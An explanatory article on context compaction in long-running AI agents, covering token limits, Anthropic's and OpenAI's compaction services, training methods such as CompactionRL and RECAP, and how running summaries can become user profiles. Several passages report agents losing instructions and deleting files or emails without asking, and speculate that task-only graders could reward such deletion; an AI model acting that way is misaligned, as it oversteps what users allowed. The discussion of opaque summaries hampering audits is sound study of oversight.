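# Context compaction and self-summarization in long-running AI agents

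## What context compaction is and when a summary becomes a profile

Context compaction keeps an AI agent running after its history has grown too long for the underlying language model to process. Software replaces the older part of the history with something shorter, usually a summary, and the agent continues from there. According to *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), Earendil's engineering post about its coding agent, Pi, anyone who has had a long session with a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex has triggered compaction.

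The model doing the task often also writes the summary, which is called self-summarization. If the run has no fixed end, the model rewrites its summary repeatedly, and the summary may come to describe the user as well as the work.

### Tokens, windows and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can consider at once, including those in the response it is producing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to "working memory", which is separate from the much larger body of text used in training. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages. Several recent models hold about five times that. The window of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can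 be input, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon takes one million, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

An agent fills its context window quickly because each tool call and its result are added to the history sent with the next request. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", where a tool is something the surrounding program can do for the model, such as running a command or searching the web. In Earendil's description of the loop, the program first sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools and the user's message. The model answers with a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The program runs the command, appends the call and its result to the history, and sends the whole history back. The model then either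 makes another call or gives a finished answer.

The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the program has to resend everything the model should take into account. The history therefore grows with every step. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, a 2026 paper on when agents should compact, cites an average of 154 turns per problem for one coding model on a software engineering benchmark, and hundreds of tool calls per query for research agents.

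An episode is one continuous run of an agent, from a fresh start until the program discards its working state. Closing a conversation and opening an empty one ends an episode, but compaction does not, because the agent continues the same run without most of the old text.

### Why agents compact

The simplest reason for compaction is the context window's hard limit. When Pi's history outgrows the window, the provider rejects the next request with an error. With newer Claude models, Anthropic accepts the request but stops generation if the response reaches the limit. In both cases, either the user must start an empty conversation, losing earlier decisions and unfinished work, or the software must shrink the history.

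Quality also tends to fall before the window is full, an effect known as context rot. The usual reference is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), in which Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber tested 18 models. In their main experiments, they hid one sentence in a long document, asked a question that the sentence answered, and varied the amount of irrelevant text around it. The question and answer stayed fixed, so any drop in accuracy had to come from length. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike in meaning. Adding a single decoy, such as advice from a college professor when the question was about advice from a classmate, lowered accuracy further. Chroma may have an interest in this result because it works on retrieval, which competes with putting everything in the window, and the models tested date from 2025.

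Anthropic attributes the effect partly to the transformer, the architecture behind these models, in which every token can attend to every other. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² such pairs, so doubling its length quadruples the number of pairs. Training data also contain more short sequences than long ones. The result is a gradual decline.

Agents show a similar decline. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark that lengthens the description of an agent's environment, most models scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens, but their scores fell quickly as the description grew. From about 32,000 tokens, the gap between the leading models and the open-source ones widened, and in the longer settings the leading models were two to three times as accurate. Newer models have done better on some tests. Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over 256,000 to one million tokens by having a model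 trace links through a large graph. This is harder than finding a hidden sentence, since a longer input also means a bigger graph. But GraphWalks uses a fixed text, while an agent has to act hundreds of times on a text that keeps changing.

There is also evidence that context length doesn't cause the decline in performance on long runs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents that kept their natural history with agents whose history the experimenters either compressed or padded. If length were the cause, padding should have made the decline steeper and compression should have made it gentler. Each doubling of the task's horizon cut the odds of success by about 36% with the natural history, 33% with padding and 50% with compression (converted from the paper's log-odds slopes). The difference between the natural history and padding was well within chance. Agents with the natural history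 also succeeded most often at every horizon. The paper concludes that the decline comes from executing many dependent steps, and that naive truncation is likely to backfire.

Those horizons ran only from 2 to 32, and a careful summary may do better than a crude limit on the window, so the result is not a general case against compaction. But it does weaken the argument for compacting while the window still has room. Yet *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent systems now routinely compact well before the window fills, and cites a recommendation from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

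### Ways to shorten a history

Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers most of the common compaction methods, and UK AISI's *Compaction* documents them side by side. Some writers use "compaction" only for summarizing, but in Inspect it covers any replacement of older history with something shorter.

The crudest method is to drop old turns. Inspect's version keeps the system prompt, the original input and, by default, 80% of the conversation's messages, and discards more each time the history fills up. Some chat interfaces similarly drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. The agent may still need the lost material. In *LOCA-bench*, truncation forced agents to repeat tool calls to recover it.

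Clearing old tool results is a milder form of compaction, and Anthropic considers it one of the safest. A file that the agent opened forty steps ago may take up thousands of tokens and no longer matter. Inspect removes the model's extended reasoning from older turns first, then the results of all but the three most recent tool calls. By default it keeps the calls, so the history still records that the agent opened the file.

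Summarizing replaces the old history with new prose. In Claude Code, the model condenses the message history, keeping details such as design decisions and unresolved bugs, and the agent continues with the summary plus the five files it accessed most recently. Pi leaves roughly the last 20,000 tokens of messages untouched and summarizes everything before them in a separate request, whose system prompt calls the model a "context summarization assistant". Summarizing is difficult because the model must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Chen and colleagues found that omissions accounted for roughly 90% of the failures that compaction caused in their coding and web-browsing tests. Distortions made up much of the rest. In one example, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary changed this to an instruction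 to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

An agent can also save notes to a file outside the window. Inspect warns the model when the threshold is near, so it can write decisions, discoveries and next steps to a memory directory before compaction removes them. Anthropic describes an agent playing Pokémon that kept maps and running tallies this way over thousands of game steps and reloaded them after each reset. Unlike a summary, a memory file remains available to the agent in new sessions, after the episode that produced it has ended.

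### The arithmetic of an endless run

A hypothetical calculation shows how repeated summarizing affects the limit. Suppose compaction starts when the context reaches 150,000 tokens, each summary takes 3,000 tokens, and fixed instructions take another 5,000. (Commercial defaults vary, and the section on Claude's compaction gives one service's settings.) The figure for instructions is realistic. In the simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the agent's notes from earlier sessions take 680, and details of the computer it is running on take 280, for a total of 5,160.

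Each cycle after a compaction then has room for

150,000 − 3,000 − 5,000 = 142,000 new tokens.

A hundred cycles cover about 14.2 million tokens, or roughly 35,000 pages at Anthropic's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. The model never processes more than 150,000 tokens at once. The same calculation applies beyond a hundred cycles.

This works only if the summary stays the same size. If the agent kept every old summary whole and added a new one at each compaction, the summaries would leave less and less room for new material. After 48 compactions they would occupy 144,000 tokens, and the run would stall at about 3.6 million tokens in total. To run indefinitely, the agent needs a running summary, which the model carries forward and rewrites at each compaction, partly from the previous version.

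Compaction doesn't change how much the model can hold at once, but it removes the limit on how old that information can be. A detail from the first hour can affect an answer millions of tokens later if it survives every rewriting of the summary. If a detail has a 99% chance of surviving each rewriting, independently, its chance of surviving a hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 95%, it is below 1%. But a lost detail returns to the context when the user mentions it again, and facts about a person (a job, a child's school, a dislike of long answers) seem more likely to recur than the line number of an old bug.

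Such facts also take up little room. A 200-word description of a person needs around 270 tokens, under a tenth of the 3,000-token summary. It can include an occupation, a city, a family situation, a health condition, some political leanings and how the person likes to be spoken to.

The context limit used to be one reason to expect an AI to learn only so much about a user in one run. Some proposals for limiting what AI systems know about people rely on the systems forgetting the user between episodes, and a bounded window provided part of that limit by default. Companies already sell agents that can keep working beyond a single window. Anthropic describes its model Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens", and The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* describes a successor that works on its own for hours or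 days. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) lists three always-on assistants for personal use: OpenAI's dots, Grok Bot and Meta's Muse.

A model won't necessarily describe the user just because the summary has room for it. Inspect's default summarization prompt lists five things to include: the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. Pi's lists the goal, progress and key decisions. Neither lists the user, although "context to preserve" could include almost anything.

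### What counts as a profile

A user profile is a lasting record about a person, rather than the task, that shapes how a system treats that person. Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines the related concept of profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as work performance, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability and behaviour. The EU is negotiating amendments to the regulation, but member states want to keep its current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

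The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from an EU advisory body on data protection, break the definition of profiling into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate something about a person. Sorting customers by age for an overall picture of a clientele therefore need not be profiling. The guidelines' example of speeding fines is closer to a running summary. A fine based on one camera's evidence does not necessarily involve profiling, but it does if someone monitors the driver's habits over time and sets the fine according to them.

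The legal definition of profiling and the working definition of a user profile each cover cases that the other doesn't. Under the GDPR, profiling depends on whether the purpose is to evaluate someone, and the evaluation need not leave a lasting record. A user profile has to last and affect how the user is treated, but it can consist of plain facts that nobody has evaluated, such as "the user is vegetarian". A summary could therefore become a profile in the ordinary sense even if nobody set out to profile the user.

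Whether one has done so is a factual matter that differs from system to system. Five questions help to settle it.

1. Who wrote the record? It may be the user, the model doing the task, or another model, since both Pi and Inspect can hand the summary to a different one. Users know what they typed, but they may not know what a model concluded from it. The Article 29 Working Party treats such inferences as "new" personal data, which the person never provided.
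2. Is it about the person or the task? "The tests fail on Windows" is about the task, and "the user loses patience with long explanations" is about the person. A side constraint, meaning a standing instruction about how the agent may do a task, such as "ask before deleting", falls somewhere between. It governs the work, but a dozen of them amount to a fair sketch of someone's habits.
3. How long does it last? A summary normally goes when its episode ends, while a memory file can stay for years. For an assistant that never stops running, the difference may not amount to much.
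4. Does it change later answers? A file that no program ever loads into the context has no effect on what the model writes. The direct test is to put the same request to the system with and without the record and compare the answers.
5. Can the person read and erase it? Pi stores its summary as readable text. Inspect can instead leave compaction to the model's provider, which returns the history in a format of its own. The GDPR gives people a right to see and correct the data behind a profile and, in certain circumstances, to have the profile erased. Erasure is complicated by derived copies, meaning summaries, notes or index entries made from an original message. Inspect, for example, keeps the full history even after compaction has shortened what the model receives, so the same fact can sit in two places. A user who deletes a message about a diagnosis has not necessarily deleted the line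 about it in a summary that the model wrote two hours later.

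## Claude's compaction: a readable summary written to continue the task

Anthropic's compaction service shortens a conversation by summarizing it on Anthropic's servers, and returns the summary as ordinary text. The service is part of the Claude API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Anthropic's models. It can therefore run inside a coding tool, a customer service agent or a chat app, usually without the user knowing.

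### From the trigger to the block

The developer turns compaction on by adding one setting to each request. According to Anthropic's original documentation, the API then counts the input tokens. When the count passes a trigger (150,000 by default, with a minimum of 50,000), Claude writes a summary of the conversation so far. The API puts the summary in a labelled part of the response called a compaction block, and Claude then continues its answer.

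When the developer's program next sends the history, the API ignores everything before the compaction block, so the program can keep or delete the old messages without changing what Claude sees. Amazon's guide to compaction on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, gives sample figures in which Claude reads 180,000 tokens and writes a 3,500-token summary, about 2% of the original length.

If the context fills up again, Claude writes a new summary that replaces the old one. *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial (He, 2026), explains that the new summary draws on the user's messages, Claude's messages, tool results and earlier compaction blocks. The user's own words are therefore summarized along with everything else, whereas clearing old tool results leaves those words intact.

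Since September 14, 2026, developers have also been able to use compaction on demand, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The developer's program decides when to compact and sends a separate request for the summary. It can do this in the background while the conversation continues, and it can keep the latest turns word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends this version wherever it is available, although both it and the threshold version are still in beta. The threshold version keeps its original trigger and default prompt.

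The newer block also carries a digital signature, so the API rejects the block if anyone has altered it. Developers can still read the summary inside, whereas OpenAI's equivalent is encrypted and not meant for people to read.

### What the default prompt covers

In the threshold version, Claude's default instructions for writing the summary are about 80 words long. They describe the history as a partial transcript of work on a task and explain that the summary will replace it so Claude can make further progress. The only guidance on content is to "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

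The prompt doesn't contain the word "user". It has no instruction to include or leave out facts about the person, so Claude includes a personal detail in the summary if it seems useful for the task.

How much this keeps out depends on the task. A user's family situation is unlikely to help Claude fix a bug. But Anthropic also recommends compaction for chat products where users keep one conversation going for a long time, and there the user's circumstances may be most of what Claude needs to know. A meal-planning assistant that forgot an allergy could suggest harmful meals.

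Claude's separate memory feature, which carries information between conversations in Anthropic's own apps, leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user turns on a setting, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The default compaction prompt has no such rule. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because losing a health detail halfway through a conversation can do more harm than failing to carry it into the next one, but the case is weaker if the conversation never ends.

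### Two summaries that Claude wrote

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), another Anthropic tutorial, prints some summaries in full. In the first demonstration, Claude processed five simulated customer-support tickets and compacted its history whenever the context passed 5,000 tokens, a deliberately low threshold. The run used 34% fewer tokens than one without compaction, but the two runs had different tickets, so the comparison is rough.

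Claude compacted its context twice. Both summaries named the customers and described their problems, since that was the task. The second dropped one customer's tracking number and most of the notes on refund policy, but added parts of two email addresses for another customer, because the addresses didn't match and Claude had to point this out. So a summary written only to continue the task can still contain personal data, in this case about people outside the conversation.

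In the second demonstration, a chat user asked three questions about decorators, a feature of the Python programming language. Navid used a longer prompt with the same five headings as Inspect's. Under "context to preserve", the prompt lists "User preferences or style requirements".

Claude wrote that "The user appears to be a learner" and that it should therefore build up concepts gradually and avoid unexplained jargon. The user had asked for neither, so these instructions rest on a guess about the person, though a sensible one. Claude also recorded a style of headers, short code blocks and a brief closing summary, which came from its own earlier answers. Claude noted in the same compaction summary that the user had given no explicit constraints, but a later reader could still easily mistake the style for the user's preference.

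One short chat can't show how often this happens, but Claude wrote something about the person as well as the task after only three questions and fewer than 5,000 tokens.

### Changing the instructions

Developers can write their own summarizing instructions, which replace the default prompt entirely. Anthropic's example instruction is to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. A developer who used only that instruction would lose the default prompt's instruction to include next steps.

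A developer could also tell Claude to leave out health information, or to list everything the user has revealed about themselves. The user normally wouldn't see either instruction. In the on-demand version, a classifier screens custom instructions, and the API refuses to summarize if the classifier flags them. Amazon documents the refusal but not the criteria, so it's unclear whether a request for a personal profile would pass.

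The threshold version can also pause after Claude writes the summary, so that the developer's program can add material before Claude continues, such as the last few messages verbatim. This helps preserve side constraints. If the user has said "ask before deleting", the program can put that sentence back after every compaction instead of relying on Claude to keep it. *Auto-Compaction*, a book chapter about Claude Code, describes the kind of lapse this could prevent, in which the model forgets an interface that the user explicitly asked it to preserve five minutes earlier. A later section covers a more serious loss, in which an agent deleted emails.

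Pausing also lets the program end the run. Anthropic's sample code sets the trigger at 100,000 tokens and the total budget at three million, and prompts Claude to wrap up after 30 compactions.

### Claude Code's longer prompt

Claude Code uses a more detailed prompt, which outside developers have extracted from the program. Claude first works through the conversation in an analysis block and then writes a summary in nine sections. My Weird Prompts' *How Claude Code's Conversation Compaction Actually Works* lists them as:

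- the user's intent, as a direct quote
- core technical concepts
- relevant files and code
- errors and how Claude fixed them
- the reasoning used to solve the problem
- a summary of all the user's messages
- remaining to-do items
- current work
- suggested next steps

barazany.dev's *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, whose author had Claude analyse the source code, also counts nine sections. Decode Claude's *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System* paraphrases the prompt as a shorter checklist. It includes what the user asked for and how that changed, but has no separate entry for the user's messages, so the evidence for that section is thinner.

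None of the nine sections is about the user as a person. A correction from the user can appear both under errors and fixes and in the summary of user messages. The summary of user messages matters most for personal details, because what goes in it depends on who wrote it. Under Claude Code's prompt, a remark like "I'm at the hospital this afternoon, so just carry on" still belongs in that section after the afternoon is over, whereas the API's default prompt gives Claude a reason to drop it by then.

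The summary has plenty of room for such remarks. According to *Context & Autocompact*, a guide based on the source code, Claude Code reserves 20,000 tokens for the summary, and about 99.99% of summaries fit within 17,400. A 17,400-token summary is roughly 13,000 words, nearly six times as long as the 3,000-token summary in the first section's calculation.

After compacting, Claude Code restores the to-do list and tells Claude to continue "without asking the user any further questions". This saves users from repeating themselves, but Claude also won't check with them whether the summary is right.

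Users can influence what the summary keeps by starting compaction themselves and naming a focus, or by keeping a short set of compaction instructions with the project. Claude Code adds these to its own prompt, whereas custom instructions in the API replace the default prompt.

### A constructed example

Suppose a user is writing a grant application with an assistant that uses the API's default prompt. The user mentions that the application is due at noon on Friday, that migraines limit them to about 20 minutes of screen time at once, and that they prefer short sentences and no bullet points. By the time the context reaches the compaction trigger, Claude has drafted the project description, started on the budget and found that the fund caps equipment spending.

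The table shows a summary that the prompt could produce. The user, the conversation and the summary are all invented.

| Line in the summary | Task or person? |
|---|---|
| Helping the user apply to the city arts fund. Deadline: Friday, noon. | Task |
| Project description finished. Budget half done. | Task |
| The fund allows at most 20% of the budget for equipment. | Task |
| User gets migraines and can read for about 20 minutes at a time, so send one section at a time. | Both: a health fact and a side constraint |
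| User prefers short sentences and no bullet points. | Person, though it also governs the work |
| User seems anxious about the deadline. Be reassuring. | Person, inferred by Claude |
| Next: finish the budget and ask the user to check it. | Task |

The migraine line satisfies the prompt because it helps Claude pace the work. "Send one section at a time" would have helped just as much without revealing the diagnosis, but the prompt doesn't ask Claude to keep the instruction and omit the reason. The style preference is also ambiguous. The user may have meant the application, Claude's replies or both, and the summary omits the original wording, which might have made this clear.

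Suppose the user then submits the application and asks for help planning a trip. The deadline, the budget and the equipment cap are no longer useful, so Claude can drop them the next time it compacts. The migraines, the preferred style and the supposed anxiety could still affect how it plans the trip. If Claude keeps whatever seems helpful, a running summary that spans many tasks should lose task details faster than personal ones. This prediction is based on the wording of the prompt, and a model might behave differently.

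### Who holds the summary

Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes threshold compaction as stateless, meaning the API returns the summary and the developer's program has to keep it and send it back each time it calls the API. But Anthropic may still retain a copy of what passes through its servers.

Organizations can ask Anthropic for zero data retention, under which it doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the response. Threshold compaction is eligible. The arrangement doesn't cover Anthropic's consumer plans or Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic stores session transcripts until the customer deletes them. It also excludes the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards unless Anthropic expressly authorizes it. Otherwise, Anthropic keeps data from those models for 30 days and then deletes it automatically, unless its safety systems have flagged the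 data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years.

The arrangement also does not affect the developer's own copy. An app could keep the summary and every original message indefinitely while Anthropic stored neither.

Full transcripts can last much longer than the summaries. Some business customers' administrators use Anthropic's Compliance API to access employees' sessions. For these customers, Anthropic's default retention period for transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' computers is six years, though zero data retention and some other settings change this. An employer could therefore read a remark years after compaction removed it from Claude's context.

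### Answers to the five questions

1. Who wrote the record? Claude did, usually the same model that was doing the task. The developer can change the instructions, and a Claude Code user can add to them.

2. Is it about the person or the task? It is mainly about the task, but there is no rule keeping the person out. Navid's chat summary contained an inference about the user after three questions. Claude Code's prompt makes personal remarks more likely to survive if it does include a section on all the user's messages.

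3. How long does it last? In the API, it lasts as long as the developer's program keeps sending it back, which has no fixed limit. Claude Code's separate memory file lasts longer: the program loads its first 200 lines or 25KB into new sessions. Anthropic describes its contents as build commands, patterns and mistakes to avoid.

4. Does it change later answers? It is designed to, since the summary stands in for the earlier conversation. The instruction to avoid jargon with an apparent learner would affect almost any later explanation. Navid didn't compare answers with and without that line, so the size of the effect is unknown.

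5. Can the person read and erase it? The developer can read it, but the user of an app can do so only if the developer provides a way. Erasing one line is awkward in the on-demand version because of the signature. The developer could compact again with instructions to leave the detail out, then delete the old block and any original messages that contain it. Asking Claude in the chat to forget about the migraines would add another message about migraines to the history, which Claude would then summarize.

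## OpenAI's encrypted summaries and how models are trained to write them

OpenAI's compaction service does the same job as Anthropic's but returns the condensed history in an encrypted item. A developer can store the item and send it back but can't read it. OpenAI calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to produce readable summaries. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes an early version in which the user typed a command, the model wrote a summary as an ordinary message, and Codex replaced the old conversation with that message. Codex now compacts automatically once the history passes a limit, and gets back an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found at least one compaction in 477 of 2,739 Codex sessions (17.4%). Those 477 sessions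 averaged about four compactions each.

### The threshold and the compact endpoint

A developer can set a token threshold, which is 200,000 in OpenAI's sample code. When a conversation crosses it, OpenAI's server compacts the history while answering, much as Anthropic's does, and adds the encrypted item to the response. The developer can also force compaction by putting a trigger at the end of a request.

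For more control, OpenAI offers a separate compact endpoint, an address that handles only compaction requests. The developer's program sends the whole context, which must still fit in the model's window, and gets back a shorter one to use in the next request. OpenAI tells developers to pass the shorter context on unchanged.

### Which messages stay word for word

OpenAI's reference page for the compact endpoint, *Compact conversation*, describes the output as "a list of all user messages, followed by a single compaction item". In the page's example, a user asks for a landing page for a dog petting café, and the model writes one. After compaction, the request remains in plain text, but an encrypted string replaces the model's reply.

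OpenAI used to be more explicit about what compaction keeps. In *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes an earlier version of the guide, according to which all prior user messages stayed verbatim and one encrypted item replaced the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. In the current guide, OpenAI says only that the new window "can also include retained items from the previous window". The reference page still supports the old rule, but the current guide's wording would also allow OpenAI to drop some messages.

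It may need that room. If someone sends an always-on assistant 50 messages a day, averaging 40 tokens each, the messages alone will reach 200,000 tokens in 100 days, however well the service compresses everything else. Coding agents are less likely to have this problem, since most of their history comes from tools.

The user's words have less protection when the threshold triggers compaction. OpenAI tells developers who manage the history themselves that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item, because that item carries the context the model needs. Anything that survives from the dropped messages is then inside the encrypted item. OpenAI's sample code for the manual trigger also seems to rely on the item to carry context. In it, a user asks for a trip to Kyoto, the program compacts the conversation, and the user asks which city the trip is to. The guide mentions only that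 a compaction item is returned, so the model presumably has to find the answer in that item.

Keeping messages verbatim protects a side constraint such as "ask before deleting" from a bad paraphrase, but it also preserves passing remarks like the one about the hospital.

### Two meanings of "stateless"

OpenAI describes the compact endpoint as "fully stateless", meaning that its servers don't have to store anything between requests, as with Anthropic's threshold compaction. Bolin explains that Codex resends its history to keep its requests stateless and support customers with zero data retention. OpenAI keeps these customers' decryption keys but not their data. The customer's program holds the encrypted item, and OpenAI decrypts it when the program sends it back.

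"Stateless" could also describe an agent that starts each request with no information from previous ones. Codex isn't stateless in this sense, because its program sends the encrypted item back with each request. Similarly, doctors at a clinic that keeps no records could still know each patient's history if the clinic gave patients sealed files to bring to their next appointments.

A stateless service can therefore support an agent that remembers a user indefinitely. Developers can also have OpenAI store the conversation, so their program sends only the new message and an identifier for the previous response. In both cases, the agent continues from the earlier conversation.

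### What a user or auditor can find out

OpenAI says the item carries "key prior state and reasoning". In automatic compaction, it also holds the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation. Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. It is unclear from these descriptions what form the contents take or whether they include anything about the user.

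An auditor can save the history before compaction, as UK AISI's Inspect does. The saved history shows which facts from the conversation the item could contain, but not which ones it does. It also may not reveal inferences the model first made during compaction, such as that the user was anxious.

The other option is to test the model's behaviour, by asking it about the user or by comparing its answers with and without the item. One developer in the forum thread asked about information that had disappeared into the encrypted item and got an accurate answer. A test like this can show that a fact has survived, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is gone, because the model might fail to recall it when asked and still act on it later.

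The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June, Codex has also encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives its subagents when it uses certain models. A bug report asked OpenAI to keep a readable copy on the developer's computer. OpenAI hadn't explained the change, but The Decoder suggests that the company may want to stop rivals from training on the text or avoid storing plain text on its servers. Either reason could also apply to compaction. But a company can avoid storing the data without hiding the summary from its customers, since Anthropic's threshold compaction produces a readable summary and qualifies for zero data retention.

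### What OpenAI has said about training

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

Both the announcement and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describe training on real software engineering tasks, such as reviewing code, but neither explains what the training rewarded. The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor. But OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning setting and didn't report its score without compaction, so it's unclear how much the training across compactions contributed.

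Two methods that academic researchers published in 2026 show how such training can work, though OpenAI's own method may differ.

### CompactionRL: one reward for the work and the summary

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes summary writing among those choices. The method is already used in training GLM-5.2, a large open model.

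The model works on a task until it has fewer than 10,240 tokens left in its context budget:

context budget − length of history < 10,240

With a budget of 80,000 tokens, compaction starts at about 70,000. The program then asks the model for a summary under nine headings, including one for all user messages. The headings are nearly the same as those outside developers report for Claude Code. The model continues from its system prompt, the summary and the exact text of the last two turns. Compaction can happen up to three times per attempt.

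An attempt consists of execution segments, in which the model works on the task, and summary segments, in which it writes a summary. At the end, the grader checks whether the model solved the task, and every segment receives the same reward. There is no separate reward for a good summary, because Li and colleagues thought a hand-designed measure might miss the details that matter for continuing the task.

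Sharing one reward makes it hard to assign credit. If training treated each segment as a complete attempt, an early summary would seem to have led directly to a success that came much later. Li and colleagues therefore estimate how much each token improved on the expected result, and then reduce that estimate for earlier segments:

adjusted credit = (γλ)ᴺ × credit within the segment

Here *N* is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments, and γ and λ are discount factors. In the experiments, γ was 1 and λ was slightly less than 1. If their product were 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 generated tokens would keep about 37% of its credit. Without this correction, the larger of the two models tested scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 66.4%.

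The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved with compaction switched on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work in a computer's command line.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
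| Compaction during training, but no training on the summaries | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

The last two rows show what training on the summaries added. On SWE-bench it added less than two points, about as much as scores varied between runs. The gains on Terminal-Bench were larger, at 7.8 and 4.5 points. The quality of a summary can matter a good deal, even when the model using it stays the same. In a separate experiment, GLM-4.7-Flash always did the work while different models wrote the summaries, and its SWE-bench score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

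CompactionRL's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, but they became shorter when Li and colleagues left the summaries out of the training. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, rated CompactionRL's summaries 3.52 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.30 for summaries from a model trained without compaction. The largest improvement was in preserving the task's requirements. In weaker summaries, a temporary debugging choice sometimes appeared as the final solution, or work was marked as finished when it still broke an explicit requirement.

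### RECAP: acting as if the full history were there

The final task reward is a weak measure of any one summary's quality, because so much else affects the result. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent behaving as it would have with the full history.

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training the program still has the old history, so it can compare the probability of the agent's chosen token given the summary with its probability given the full history. It does this for every token the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task:

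distortion = sum of log(probability with summary ÷ probability with full history)

The average of this quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Suppose one token commits the agent to deleting a file, and its probability is 50% with the summary but 1% with the full history, perhaps because the summary left out an instruction to keep the file. That token adds log(50), or about 3.9, to the distortion.

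RECAP rewards summaries that cause less distortion. It also trains the agent's later actions directly, using the same model with the full history as a teacher. Both of these are in addition to the usual task reward:

total objective = task success − weight × distortion

Jiang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a 32,000-token limit and up to three compactions. On BrowseComp-Plus, which poses hard research questions about a fixed set of documents, accuracy was 62.8% with RECAP and 58.2% with the task reward alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it was 51.1% with RECAP and 46.8% without. When they trained and tested the same model with a 128,000-token window and no compaction, it scored 63.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified. RECAP therefore closed most of the gap in search and about half of it in coding.

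The coding result is also less certain, because two of the four weights Jiang and colleagues tried for the distortion term did slightly worse than the task reward alone. The two parts of the method worked best together. Rewarding the summaries without training the later actions lowered accuracy in search and raised it by only about a point in coding.

RECAP has a limitation that matters for very long runs. At the second compaction, the "full history" is only the context just before it, which includes the first summary but not the text that summary replaced. If the first summary dropped a fact, the teacher doesn't have it either, so training doesn't penalize the second summary for leaving it out.

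### What each objective favours

The reported tests for both methods cover only search and coding, so they don't show what either method does with personal data. But the objectives suggest some likely effects.

A task reward encourages the model to keep a personal fact only if the fact raises the score. Remembering the migraines of the grant applicant in the previous section's example wouldn't raise a score based on software tests, but it could raise one given by the user a lot. A task reward also doesn't push the model to remove a useless personal detail unless the detail distracts it or takes up space it needs.

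Matching full-context behaviour preserves the effects of anything about the user that shaped that behaviour, even if it has no bearing on the task. Suppose the model had been sending the grant applicant one section at a time because of the migraines. A summary that led it to send the whole application at once would cause high distortion. The instruction "send one section at a time" could prevent this without mentioning the migraines, because the objective compares actions, not the summary's wording. The objective can also preserve unwelcome effects, such as constant reassurance for a user whom the model had wrongly judged to be anxious. RECAP uses both objectives, so either could lead it to keep something personal.

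Neither objective does much to protect instructions that rarely matter. "Ask before deleting" may have no effect until the agent is about to delete something. If that doesn't happen before the next compaction, a summary that omits the instruction may cause almost no distortion. A grader that checks only the finished work might even give a higher score to an agent that deletes without asking.

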